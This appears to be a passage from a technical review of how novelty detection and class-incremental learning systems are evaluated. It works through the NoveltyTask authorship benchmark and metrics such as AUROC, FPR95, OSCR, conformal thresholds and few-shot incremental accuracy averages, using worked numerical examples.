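- The "mean" detector averages the probabilities of every reviewer except the most likely one.
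- Placeholders, a method from 2021, gives the classifier spare outputs for unknown classes and trains them partly on artificial examples that blend two known classes.
- A few-shot method compares each review with a prototype of each class.

The softmax detector had the largest area in the detection stage. In the accommodation stage, with a classifier retrained from scratch, the average of the ten overall F1 scores (which closely approximates the area) was 68.5 for Mahalanobis distance, 68.3 for softmax, 67.1 for the few-shot method, 66.0 for Placeholders, 61.4 for the mean detector and 47.5 for Euclidean distance. At 10,000 flags, Placeholders had the highest score, 78.4, and Mahalanobis distance was fourth with 77.3. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs or other splits of the reviewers, so the order of the top four means little.

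Two of the low scores are puzzling. The mean detector scored seven points below the softmax detector, but as described, the two should rank the reviews identically, because the probabilities of the other 99 reviewers sum to one minus the highest probability. The code probably averaged something else, such as the raw scores. Euclidean distance may have scored poorly because a confident answer puts nearly all its probability on one reviewer and so lies far from the average answer, which would make the detector flag reviews it should accept. But Mahalanobis distance should have the same problem, and it did well.

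### Three ways to update the classifier

Retraining builds a new classifier for all 200 reviewers from the original 50,000 reviews and the feedback. Fine-tuning on the feedback alone continues training the old classifier, which needs spare outputs from the start for the new reviewers. The remaining method fine-tunes on the feedback plus a sample of the old training data. It takes as many reviews from each known reviewer as there are from the novel reviewer who appears most often in the feedback. At 10,000 flags, that is about 95 reviews per known reviewer, so the update trains on roughly 17,500 reviews, compared with 58,000 for retraining.

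With the softmax detector and retraining, 1,000 flags gave an F1 of 14.57 on novel classes. A low score is expected, since 1,000 flags supply at most ten examples per novel reviewer on average. The F1 rose to 58.96 with 5,000 flags and 73.42 with 10,000, compared with 80.81 on known classes. The table gives the scores for all three methods at 10,000 flags, in percent.

| | Retrain on old data and feedback | Fine-tune on feedback only | Fine-tune on feedback and sampled old data |
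|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes: precision | 73.92 | 17.97 | 84.55 |
| Known classes: recall | 89.11 | 1.25 | 84.18 |
| Known classes: F1 | 80.81 | 2.34 | 84.36 |
| Novel classes: precision | 86.08 | 51.21 | 78.58 |
| Novel classes: recall | 64.00 | 80.49 | 75.10 |
| Novel classes: F1 | 73.42 | 62.60 | 76.80 |
| Overall precision | 80.00 | 34.59 | 81.57 |
| Overall recall | 76.55 | 40.87 | 79.64 |
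| Overall F1 | 78.24 | 37.47 | 80.59 |

The published tables print each detector's name beneath its rows. A reader who takes the names for headings will credit the softmax detector with the results of Placeholders, which are close but not the same (10.07 on novel classes at 1,000 flags and 73.78 at 10,000, with retraining). Varshney and colleagues report in their text that softmax and Mahalanobis distance come out best under retraining, which matches the tables only if each name belongs to the rows above it.

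Fine-tuning on the feedback alone causes catastrophic forgetting. The feedback contains no reviews by known reviewers, so the classifier learns to predict a novel reviewer almost every time. Recall on known classes was 32% after 1,000 flags, 8% after 5,000 and 1% after 10,000. In a larger version of the experiment, with 50,000 flags, it was 0.00%.

More feedback can also lower a system's score in the accommodation stage. With this update method, overall F1 reached 43 at 3,000 flags but had fallen to 37 by 10,000, because the extra feedback hurt performance on the old classes more than it improved performance on the new ones. Varshney and colleagues designed the test expecting a better detector to earn more feedback and the extra feedback to improve accommodation. An evaluator who paired a good detector with this update might therefore wrongly conclude that the detector was bad.

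Adding the sampled old data repairs nearly all of the damage and slightly beats retraining, by 80.59 to 78.24 in overall F1, with less than a third of the training data. Much of the improvement over retraining may come from class balance, though Varshney and colleagues treat the result mainly as a gain in efficiency. The retraining set has 500 reviews for each known reviewer and about 80 for each novel one, which teaches the classifier to favor known reviewers. The sampled set has similar numbers for both. Retraining from scratch on the same balanced sample would have tested this explanation, but the experiments don't include it.

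### Why the gap looks smaller in F1

With retraining, the known and novel classes differ by 25 points in recall (89.11 and 64.00) but by only 7 in F1. When the classifier fails to recognise a novel review, it often assigns it to a known reviewer. This lowers precision on the known classes, so failure to learn the novel classes also reduces F1 on the known ones.

The size of this spill can be estimated from the table. The classifier correctly named the authors of about 44,600 of the 50,000 reviews by known reviewers. With a precision of 73.92%, it must have given a known reviewer as its answer about 60,000 times, so some 15,700 of those answers were wrong. Confusion among the known reviewers themselves can explain at most 5,400 of them. The other 10,000 or so were reviews by novel reviewers, and they make up more than half of the 18,000 novel reviews that the classifier got wrong. (The estimate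 is rough because the published precision appears to be an average over classes.)

The same effect makes the known classes seem to improve as the feedback grows. As the number of flags grew from 1,000 to 10,000, known-class F1 rose from 67.96 to 80.81, although the classifier received no new examples of known reviewers and its recall on them stayed close to 90%. The gain came entirely from precision, which rose from 55% to 74% because the classifier assigned fewer novel reviews to known reviewers.

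F1 also hides a large difference between two of the update methods. The F1 gap between known and novel classes is 7.4 points with retraining and 7.6 with the sampled old data, but the recall gap shrinks from 25 points to 9. An evaluator who wants to know how well a system has learned the new classes should look at recall first, then use precision to see which classes the errors moved to.

Overall precision is the unweighted average of the precision on known classes and the precision on novel classes. Overall recall is the same average of the two recalls, and overall F1 is computed from these two averages. Varshney and colleagues call their F1 a micro-average, but a micro-average would make precision and recall equal, since every review gets exactly one answer. Overall recall equals accuracy because the accommodation stage has as many novel reviews as known ones.

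The ranking reverses when novel reviewers write a small enough share of the reviews. If they wrote only 10% and each classifier kept its recalls on known and novel reviewers, the retrained classifier would classify 0.9 × 89.11 + 0.1 × 64.00, or 86.6%, of reviews correctly, against 83.3% for the one fine-tuned with sampled old data. The fine-tuned classifier is ahead only when novel reviewers write more than about 31% of the reviews.

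### How much of the gap is a shortage of examples

A known reviewer has 500 training reviews, while a novel one has at most 100, and fewer when the detector misses some. The main experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being new from that of having fewer examples. Varshney and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the shortage, and two larger versions of the experiment in their appendix, with 200 and 500 detection reviews per reviewer, support this explanation. The results below are for the softmax detector and retraining, when the number of flags equals the number of novel reviews.

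| Detection reviews per reviewer | Known recall | Novel recall | Known F1 | Novel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.11 | 64.00 | 80.81 | 73.42 |
| 200 | 89.01 | 78.57 | 84.72 | 84.10 |
| 500 | 88.49 | 92.15 | 88.47 | 92.86 |

With 500 detection reviews per reviewer, the classifier did better on the novel classes than on the known ones. It didn't have more examples of the novel classes, because feedback could supply at most 500 per reviewer and each known reviewer also had 500. Most likely, the 100 reviewers in the novel group happened to be easier to recognise. If so, the main experiment understates how much a shortage of examples hurts performance. Swapping the two groups of reviewers, or repeating the experiment with several random splits, would test this.

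Varshney and colleagues also plotted each novel reviewer's F1 in the accommodation stage against the number of that person's reviews in the feedback, and found that reviewers with more examples generally had higher scores. This is weaker evidence than the larger experiments, because a reviewer with a distinctive style is probably easier both to detect and to learn, so the plot would slope upward even if the extra examples made no difference.

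### What the design leaves out

The accommodation stage does not penalize false flags, although the 2,000 in the main experiment would leave a fifth of the known reviewers' texts in a queue with no author assigned. If only 10% of the texts were novel and the success rates stayed the same, only 31% of the queue would be novel.

A test can instead let the system learn from its false flags. *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2023) introduces a benchmark for systems that find objects in images, in which people confirm or reject each flag. Rejected flags become training data for a small detection module that keeps learning after deployment. With this feedback, the method cut the false positive rate by about 64% and left performance on the known classes unchanged. Because people only confirm or reject flags, the system learns to flag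 better but not to name the new classes. A simple extension of NoveltyTask would give the system a class name for each correct flag and a rejection for each wrong one, which is closer to what annotators do.

The evaluation also reports the two curves separately. One set of results ranks detectors by their scores in the detection stage, another ranks combinations of detector and update method in the accommodation stage, and nothing connects them at a given number of flags. A table with both stages side by side would have helped. It would show that a classifier reached 64% recall on novel reviewers and 89% on known ones by first flagging a fifth of the known reviewers' texts. Merging the stages into a single number would probably hide too much, as overall accuracy did in the camera example.

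Finally, every class has the same number of examples, a limit that Varshney and colleagues acknowledge and leave for future work. They conclude from the counts of 55 to 95 caught reviews that the detector isn't biased against any group of classes, which is reasonable for this dataset. But balanced classes make the detector look more even-handed than it would be in use. If one novel reviewer had written 1,000 reviews and another had written five, the same detector could easily have returned none from the second.

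### Later work

No later paper seems to have reused NoveltyTask itself, and work since then has tended to take up one part of it.

Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues (2024) studied the learning part in *Towards Effective Authorship Attribution*. They used collections of film reviews, news stories, blog posts and research abstracts, divided the authors in each collection into six or ten groups, and added one group at a time. At each step, the classifier trained on the new authors and was tested on every author so far. The largest collection has 1,000 authors, five times as many as NoveltyTask.

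They describe this as the first use of class-incremental learning in authorship attribution, although NoveltyTask had included one such step a year earlier. Their version has no detection stage. The system receives correctly labelled texts by each new author, and 60% of an author's texts go to training, however distinctive the author's style is. This fairly tests forgetting over many rounds, which NoveltyTask can't measure because it has only one update. But as in the 2015 open-world experiments, a missed novel input has no effect on learning.

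Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, keeps detection and adaptation together and adds a stage between them, in which the system characterises the kind of novelty before choosing how to adapt. The thesis introduces Novel Snapshot Serengeti, a benchmark of camera-trap photographs that contain several kinds of novelty. Tematelewo argues that a system built to notice unusual objects may struggle when the lighting, viewing angle or an obstruction also changes. NoveltyTask would not need the characterisation stage, because a new author is its only kind of novelty. But a flagged camera-trap photograph may show a new species, such as a raccoon, or only a known one, such as a badger, in unusual light, and the system should add a class only for the new species.

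## Scoring the detection stage

If a detector flags a badger, a known class, as novel because of unusual light, somebody labels it unnecessarily. Few of the usual detection scores count this wasted labeling. Most measure how well the detector separates known inputs from novel ones in general, but the accommodation stage depends on the particular queue of flagged inputs and how many novel inputs of each class it contains.

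### One detector at two prevalences

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 400 are novel, 300 from class A and 100 from class B. The detector flags 5% of the known inputs and 90% of class A, but only 50% of class B, perhaps because B looks more like the known classes. The queue holds 480 known inputs, 270 from A and 50 from B, so 320 of its 800 inputs are novel, a queue precision of 40%. The right-hand column shows results for the same detector when novel inputs are one-tenth as common.

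| | 4% novel | 0.4% novel |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs flagged | 480 of 9,600 | 498 of 9,960 |
| Class A flagged | 270 of 300 | 27 of 30 |
| Class B flagged | 50 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| Size of the queue | 800 | 530 |
| Queue precision | 40% | 6% |
| Recall on novel inputs | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for the answer "novel" | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Correct flags fall by 90%, while the number of false flags barely changes because nearly all the inputs already came from known classes. Annotators now review about 17 inputs for each novel one they find, up from 2.5.

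### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall on novel inputs against the share of known inputs flagged as the detector's threshold moves from strict to lenient. It equals the probability that a random novel input gets a more unusual score than a random known one, with ties counted as half. If the detector in the example gives only two scores, flagged and unflagged, it flags only the novel input of a random pair with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. It gives both inputs the same score with probability 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.23. The AUROC is therefore 0.76 + 0.23/2 = 0.875.

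AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) counts this as a merit, since the score carries over between datasets with different mixes, but it also means that AUROC can't be used to predict the queue. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in security. One detector of AI agents under an attacker's control had an AUROC of 0.879, almost the same as the example's. With 2% of cases under attack and a threshold aimed at 80% recall, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. The example's detector would have a precision of 0.25 at that prevalence, because it flags 5% of known inputs, while the security detector must have flagged around 20% of the harmless cases. Several of the security detectors also flagged some kinds of harmless case more often than others, so precision depends on which known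 inputs arrive as well as on how many.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) changes with prevalence, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, so a value quoted without the prevalence is hard to interpret. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sensibly reports one value for each prevalence.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Bhatti and colleagues tested two detectors built on CLIP on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.7%, and the energy score, which combines the classifier's scores before softmax, had 87.5%. But to catch 95% of the novel images, the Mahalanobis detector had to flag 52% of the known ones and the energy detector 38%. Feeney and colleagues compared five detectors on their Minecraft scenes, with AUROCs from 55.4% to 74.5%. When they set each threshold so that 80% of flags were correct, the detector with the lowest AUROC caught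 2.9% of the novel images and the one with the highest caught 2.6%. Two detectors whose AUROCs differed by 19 points therefore performed almost equally badly at those thresholds.

### Two measures called FPR95

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, measures error at a single threshold, but studies define it in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* sets the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs, so FPR95 is the share of novel inputs wrongly accepted. Other studies, including one by Bhatti and colleagues, set the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs, so FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as novel.

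The example's detector accepts 95% of known inputs and misses 80 of the 400 novel ones, so its FPR95 is 20% under the graph survey's convention. Its FPR95 under the other convention is unknown, because that requires a threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs and this one catches only 80%. An evaluator has to state which convention a table uses.

Either version of FPR95 shows larger differences than AUROC does. In the ImageNet tests of *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the softmax detector's AUROC fell from 94% on remote novel images to 77% on similar ones, while its FPR95 rose from 27% to 75%. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On another set of novel images, a nearest-neighbour detector had a better AUROC than one that uses the largest raw score (87.7% against 86.4%) but a worse FPR95 (58.5% against 51.2%).

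A threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs can give the labelling team far too much work. The energy detector of Bhatti and colleagues had the lowest FPR95 in their study, 37.6%. At that rate, it would queue about 3,610 known inputs alongside 380 novel ones from the example's 10,000 inputs, for a precision just under 10%.

### Counting errors on the known classes

AUROC and FPR95 ignore whether the classifier assigns known inputs to the correct classes. The (K+1)-way F1 accounts for this, but averaging it over all K+1 answers gives "novel" a weight of only 1/(K+1), which is about 1% in NoveltyTask.

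Some open-set studies average F1 over the known classes only, reasoning that a missed novel input still lowers the precision of whichever known class received it. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that this reasoning fails. Suppose the example's classifier assigns the wrong known class to 480 of the 9,120 known inputs it accepts. A second system could flag 320 of those 480 inputs and give their wrong labels to the 320 novel inputs that the original flagged. Every known class would keep the same number of correct, wrong and missing answers, so the average F1 would be identical even though the second system flagged no novel inputs.

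Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which scores known and novel inputs separately. At each threshold it plots two rates:

CCR = known inputs accepted and named correctly ÷ all known inputs

FPR = novel inputs accepted as any known class ÷ all novel inputs

In the example, the correct classification rate (CCR) is 8,640/9,600, or 90%, and the FPR is 80/400, or 20%. A false positive here is a novel input that the detector accepts as known.

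The curve is most informative where the FPR is low. Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and used Devanagari characters as novel inputs. They compared an ordinary softmax network with their own method, which also trains the network to respond weakly to a set of stand-in unknowns. At an FPR of 10%, the softmax network had a CCR of 90% and their method had 98%. At an FPR of 1%, the softmax network's CCR fell to 8%, while their method's was 97%.

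Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it. *OpenAUC* shows that a generalised version of this area is the probability that the classifier names a random known input correctly and the detector ranks a random novel input as more unusual than the known one. The area cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy on known classes alone, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out, so a low value may come from a weak classifier or a weak detector. *GHOST* (2025) objects that the area, like AUROC, mixes all thresholds although a real system runs at one. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that if many novel inputs get a probability that rounds to 1, no threshold produces a low FPR and the curve stops short. The 0.9999999997 that softmax gave the point far from every animal suggests that this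 can happen easily.

OSCR doesn't describe the queue either, because CCR counts a known input as lost whether the detector flags it or the classifier misclassifies it. The example's system loses 960 known inputs, half in each way, but only the flagged half uses up labels.

### When to fix the threshold

Threshold-free measures suit early work, when a team is choosing among detectors and doesn't yet know the prevalence of novel examples or the cost of a label. Any claim about the queue needs a fixed threshold or a fixed number of flags, as in NoveltyTask, because that choice determines which examples enter the queue.

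Feeney and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, the detector finds 320 novel inputs and wastes 480 labels, so it is worth using if the benefit of finding a novel input is more than 1.5 times the harm of wasting a label. At the lower prevalence, the benefit has to be more than 15.6 times the harm.

*COSTARR* (2025) uses operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which imitates preparing a system for deployment by choosing the threshold that scores best on validation data and keeping it for the test. The score is a weighted sum of CCR and the share of novel inputs caught. With the usual weights, it equals the share of all inputs handled correctly, which in the example is (8,640 + 320)/10,000, or 89.6%. Turning the detector off would raise this score if the classifier could correctly name more than 320 of the 480 wrongly flagged inputs,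 which it probably could. OOSA can therefore favour a threshold that flags almost nothing when novel inputs are rare.

*SmoothOperator* reports the CCR at an FPR of 5% instead of OOSA, because OOSA requires a stand-in set of novel inputs. But finding the threshold where the FPR is 5% also requires novel inputs. Here they come from the test set, which a team does not have before deployment.

### Setting a threshold from known inputs

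A team without novel examples can choose the share of known inputs that it is willing to flag. Conformal methods turn this choice into a guarantee. Hold back 999 known inputs that the classifier did not train on, and score them with the detector. For each new input, compute

p = (1 + number of held-back inputs that look at least as unusual) ÷ 1,000

and flag the input if p is at most 0.05, meaning that no more than 49 of the held-back inputs look as unusual. If new known inputs come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, the system will flag at most 5% of them on average. One unlucky sample of 999 could still produce a rate of 6%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) handles this with a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate within its target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the limit in this example drops from 49 to 40.

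The guarantee covers only known inputs, so the 5% threshold does not guarantee any level of recall on A or B. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that no procedure can extend a related kind of guarantee to a class with no calibration examples. A team can roughly estimate recall by treating some known classes as unknown during validation, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) does with about half of its training classes. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those classes resemble the ones that later appear.

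The same p-values can limit the share of false flags in the queue, which matters more to the annotators. For each possible cut-off, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure divides the number of false flags expected if every input in the batch were known by the number of inputs flagged. It then uses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this ratio under a cap. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 should produce about 500 false flags among 10,000 known inputs. The detector flags 800 inputs, so the ratio is 0.625 and the predicted queue precision is about 37.5%, close to the true 40%. At the lower prevalence the ratio is 500/530, which gives a predicted precision of about 6% before any inputs are labelled. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that needs only non-novel calibration data. *Conformal Novelty Detection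 via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) extends the guarantee to p-values for which the basic procedure is not enough.

All of this fails if the known inputs change, such as when badgers grow their winter coats. Recalibrating on recent inputs is risky because some of them are novel. If the team in the example reset the threshold to flag the most unusual 5% of recent inputs, the system would flag 500 inputs instead of 800 and miss more novel ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) estimates how much of the recent data is novel and adjusts the percentile to match. It also proves that unlabelled data alone cannot distinguish a change in the known inputs from the arrival of novel ones, so the correction must rely on an assumption.

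### Raising recall by flagging everything

Flagging everything guarantees perfect recall, yet open-world object detection relies on recall. These systems draw boxes around the objects in an image and label each box with a known class or "unknown". The main score for novel objects is unknown recall, the share of annotated unknown objects that the system finds and labels "unknown". Boxes that match no annotation do not lower this score. *NEST* (2026) points out that a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown" would find almost every unknown object.

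*Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) reported that its detector, CROWD, had nearly 2.4 times the unknown recall of leading baselines. According to *NEST*, CROWD's public code keeps up to 10,000 predictions per image, while most systems keep 100. *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that excess predictions can raise unknown recall trivially, and caps them at 100 per image. Lv and colleagues reran CROWD under this cap and compared it with OrthogonalDet, the strongest earlier system in their tables. CROWD's unknown recall was 1.7, 1.2 and 1.2 times as high on the three tasks of one benchmark. On a second benchmark, it was 1.2 times as high on two tasks and lower on the other, at 25.5% against 27.9%. Lv and colleagues were promoting a competing detector, so a neutral rerun would be better evidence, but much of CROWD's original advantage seems to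 have come from keeping more predictions.

The cap is only a partial fix, because one detector may label 90 of its 100 boxes "unknown" and another only 10. *NEST* instead compares detectors at the same number of unknown predictions, where its own detector found 1.2 to 1.4 times as many unknown objects as the earlier system RandBox. Other papers combine unknown recall with precision on known classes. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the two, but extra boxes can inflate this score too.

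Researchers avoid precision because their datasets annotate only some of the objects in each image, so a box that matches no annotation may still contain a real object. In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue that the task is ill-posed, since nobody can say in advance whether a car's tyre counts as an object. They look for unknown classes only within a chosen category, such as animals, which makes precision measurable. When they measured it, three leading methods did no better than a simple baseline that uses the uncertainty of the class scores. The restriction suits camera traps well, because their operators want to hear about unknown animals but not other unknown objects.

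The field's two other common measures cover only unknown objects that the system labels as known. Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) counts them, and wilderness impact divides that count by the number of detections of known objects, excluding the mislabelled unknowns. In the running example, A-OSE is 80 and wilderness impact is 80/9,120, or 0.0088. At the lower prevalence they are 8 and 0.0008. Both improve about tenfold while queue precision falls from 40% to 6%. The comparison by Lv and colleagues contains a real example of this mismatch, in which RandBox had the best wilderness impact on all three tasks but found only 6% to 11% of the unknown objects.

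*DualMem* (2026), a method for filtering false unknowns out of a detector's output, reports the number of false unknowns per image because A-OSE and wilderness impact would not change even if the filter worked. Hosoya and colleagues note that researchers usually compute both measures at a single threshold, although the ranking of methods changes with the threshold.

### What the update needs from the queue

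The accommodation stage learns from labelled novel inputs, so the evaluator should first report how many novel inputs each label yields. In the example, 800 labels yield 320 novel inputs, or 0.40 per label, and at the lower prevalence the figure is 0.06. If people label the entire queue, this figure is queue precision. With a smaller label budget, the evaluator should compute it only for the inputs that people would label, because the most unusual part of the queue may contain a higher proportion of novel inputs than the rest. Of Bhatti and colleagues' two CLIP detectors, the Mahalanobis detector was much worse than the energy detector at 95% recall but had the higher AUPR, 81% against 76%. This suggests that its highest-scoring images were more often novel, so a team with few labels might reasonably prefer it.

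The update also needs examples of every novel class, and overall recall can be high even when recall on one class is low. In the example, recall is 80% overall but 50% for class B. A detector with 80% recall on each class would flag 240 inputs from A and 80 from B. Its queue size, precision, overall recall and F1 would be the same as the original detector's, but it would find 60% more examples of B. Suppose a class needs 30 labelled examples before the system will name it, as in the main tests of Kaymak and colleagues. If annotators draw from the queue at random, they should reach 30 examples of B after about 480 labels with the original detector and 300 with the second. At the lower prevalence, labelling the whole queue yields five examples of B, and a random draw of 100 labels contains none about 35% of the time.

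Labelling the most unusual inputs first could make this worse. A class that the detector partly misses probably has scores close to the threshold, so its inputs would be labelled last. A small budget might run out on class A and odd-looking badgers before anyone reached class B. An evaluator should therefore report recall for each novel class and how many of its examples people would label within the budget, given the labelling order.

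## Comparing accuracy on known and novel classes

After the classifier learns from the labelled part of the queue, the evaluator needs at least two accuracies, one for the known classes and one for the novel classes, and should be cautious about any number that combines them.

### One pair of accuracies, three summaries

Suppose a system has 90 known classes and 10 novel ones. After the update, choosing among all 100, it names 90% of known inputs and 60% of novel inputs correctly. If nine inputs in ten come from known classes, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60, or 87%. With equal numbers of known and novel inputs it is 75%. The harmonic mean does not depend on the mix:

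2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 72%.

The table sets this system, A, beside two invented rivals that each tie with it on one summary.

| | Known | Novel | Overall at 9:1 | Overall at 1:1 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% | 72% |
| System B | 96% | 6% | 87% | 51% | 11% |
| System C | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

When the ratio of known to novel test examples is 9:1, one percentage point of accuracy on known classes affects overall accuracy as much as nine points on novel ones. Overall accuracy then favors systems that preserve their performance on known classes, and system B ties with system A despite learning almost nothing about the novel ones. At 1:1, a point counts the same in either group. The harmonic mean gives more weight to gains in the weaker group. For system A, a point on novel classes adds 2.25 times as much as a point on known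 ones (0.90² / 0.60²), and its 18-point lead over C on known classes doesn't give it a higher harmonic mean.

The 87% estimates how often system A will be correct if the 9:1 mix holds, but it doesn't show whether the update worked.

### Accuracy before the update

To measure how much accuracy the update lost on known classes, the evaluator also needs the original classifier's accuracy. An updated classifier that names 90% of known inputs correctly has lost seven points if the original named 97% correctly, and none if the original named 90%. The evaluator should run the original classifier on the same known inputs with the detector switched off, because known inputs that the detector wrongly flags as novel are a separate loss.

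Accuracy on one class can also fall by much more than the average. If raccoons are added and the classifier starts labeling badgers as raccoons, badger accuracy might fall by 15 points while fox and hare accuracy stay the same, which lowers the average by only five points. *AccentCL* (2026), a system that adds new accents to a speech classifier, reports both the average and the worst change across the old classes.

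Accuracy on novel classes is normally zero before the update, because the old classifier cannot output those classes. Systems built on CLIP are an exception, because they can match an image to a class name without any labelled examples. *TAP* (2026), a class-incremental method that uses CLIP, includes this matching among its baselines. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence of learning from labels.

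### Formulas for several updates

When a classifier is updated more than once, researchers usually report averages over rounds. Round 1 is the original training and round T is the last. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy after round i on the classes that arrived in round j, and let A(i) be the accuracy after round i on the test inputs of all classes seen so far. For both accuracies, the classifier chooses among all classes seen by then.

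Average accuracy after the last round = (1/T) × Σ a(T, j), over j = 1 to T

Average incremental accuracy = (1/T) × Σ A(i), over i = 1 to T

Average forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [best a(i, j) before round T − a(T, j)], over j = 1 to T − 1

Here is an invented system with 80 known classes and two updates of 10 classes each, with equal numbers of test inputs per class.

| | 80 known classes | First 10 novel | Next 10 novel | All classes so far |
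|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 95% | | | 95% |
| After round 2 | 92% | 70% | | 89.6% |
| After round 3 | 90% | 62% | 58% | 84% |

The average accuracy after the last round is (90 + 62 + 58)/3, or 70%. The average incremental accuracy is (95 + 89.6 + 84)/3, or 89.5%, although the system's final accuracy on novel classes is 60%. Average forgetting is (5 + 8)/2, or 6.5 points.

"Final accuracy" could mean 70% or 84% here. *TypiCore* (2026) and *The Lie of the Average* (2025) average over rounds, which gives 70%, while *TAP* uses A(T), which gives 84%. The two measures are equal when every round has the same amount of test data, and *CI-CBM* (2026) explicitly assumes equal data in each phase. That assumption doesn't hold for a deployed classifier that starts with many classes and adds a few.

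A different weakness of average forgetting is that a system cannot forget a class it never learned. *TypiCore* also reports learning accuracy, the average of a(i, i), which measures accuracy on each group of classes immediately after the system learns it.

Class order also affects these numbers. *TypiCore* runs five random orders and gives 95% intervals, while *TAP* uses a single fixed order for every method. According to *The Lie of the Average*, even the usual three orders lead to overconfident conclusions.

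### How base classes carry the average

Few-shot class-incremental learning (FSCIL) is the research field closest to the accommodation stage. A model first trains on many examples of known classes, which the field calls "base" classes, and then learns new classes from a few examples each. The usual benchmark takes 60 base classes from a 100-class image collection and adds the other 40 in eight rounds, with five examples per new class. The main metric reported is usually average incremental accuracy, and *Can Synthetic Images Conquer Forgetting?* (2025) still uses it as one of two primary measures.

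The base classes make up 60% of the final classes but carry 77% of the weight in that average, because the early tests contain few novel classes and the first contains none. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning*, show the consequence with an imaginary model called Lazy, which keeps 85% accuracy on the base classes and scores zero on every novel class. Its average is 65.5%. On the image collection miniImageNet, that beats 11 of the 13 earlier methods that they reran. (The 85% flatters Lazy a little, since the best of those methods started at 84.2%.)

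A real model can have a high average accuracy even when it fails on the novel classes. *Latest Advancements Towards Catastrophic Forgetting under Data Scarcity* (Ma'sum, Pratama and Skrjanc, 2025) lists the accuracies of 15 methods after the last round. On CIFAR-100, L2P, which freezes a large pretrained network and trains a small set of added inputs, scored 92.07% on base classes and 0.00% on novel ones. Its average accuracy over all rounds was 70.74%. A model that scored 92.07% on the base classes in every round and learned none of the novel classes would average 70.9%.

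*OrCo* (2024) reached 43.15% accuracy on the novel classes, but its headline average of 62.10% was lower than L2P's. This comparison is unfair to OrCo in one respect, because L2P used a much larger pretrained network. It is fairer to compare L2P with a variant that replaces its trained final layer with stored class averages. This change raised novel-class accuracy from zero to 57.93%, but raised the headline average by only seven points, to 77.73%.

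Tang and colleagues' results are an even clearer example. On miniImageNet, their method raised average novel-class accuracy to 43.0%, from 22.8% for the same network without it, but the headline average rose only from 68.74% to 68.80%. Base-class accuracy must have fallen enough to cancel almost the whole gain, and a reader who saw only the headline average would miss both changes.

Some published averages have other problems. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, examined eight methods and found that five exposed the test set during base training, which lets researchers pick the epoch that happens to score best. The number of epochs also ranged from 100 to 600.

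### Proposed corrections and their weaknesses

The most common correction is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on base and novel classes. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective* (2022) adopted it because a model with 100% accuracy on 60 base classes and 0% on five new ones has an overall accuracy of 92.3% but a harmonic mean of zero. *OrCo* gives a similar example on a dataset of bird species, where 100% on base classes and 10% on the first group of novel ones gives 91.8% overall and a harmonic mean of 18.2%.

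Using the harmonic mean instead of average accuracy can change how methods rank. In the CIFAR-100 figures of Ma'sum and colleagues, the method TEEN has a higher average accuracy than OrCo (63.10% to 62.10%), but OrCo has a higher harmonic mean, averaged over the updates (57.11% to 39.81%).

Tang and colleagues argue that the harmonic mean overemphasizes novel classes because it gives known and novel classes equal weight. They add that it has no clear physical meaning, drops to zero if accuracy on either group does, and changes at an uneven rate. With known accuracy at 90%, raising novel accuracy from 5% to 10% adds 8.5 points to the harmonic mean, while raising it from 55% to 60% adds 3.7. This unevenness matters most for weak systems, where a few lucky test images can look like a real difference.

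Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* that high base accuracy still inflates the harmonic mean. This is true, but the effect is limited. If novel accuracy is 60%, even perfect base accuracy raises the harmonic mean only to 75%.

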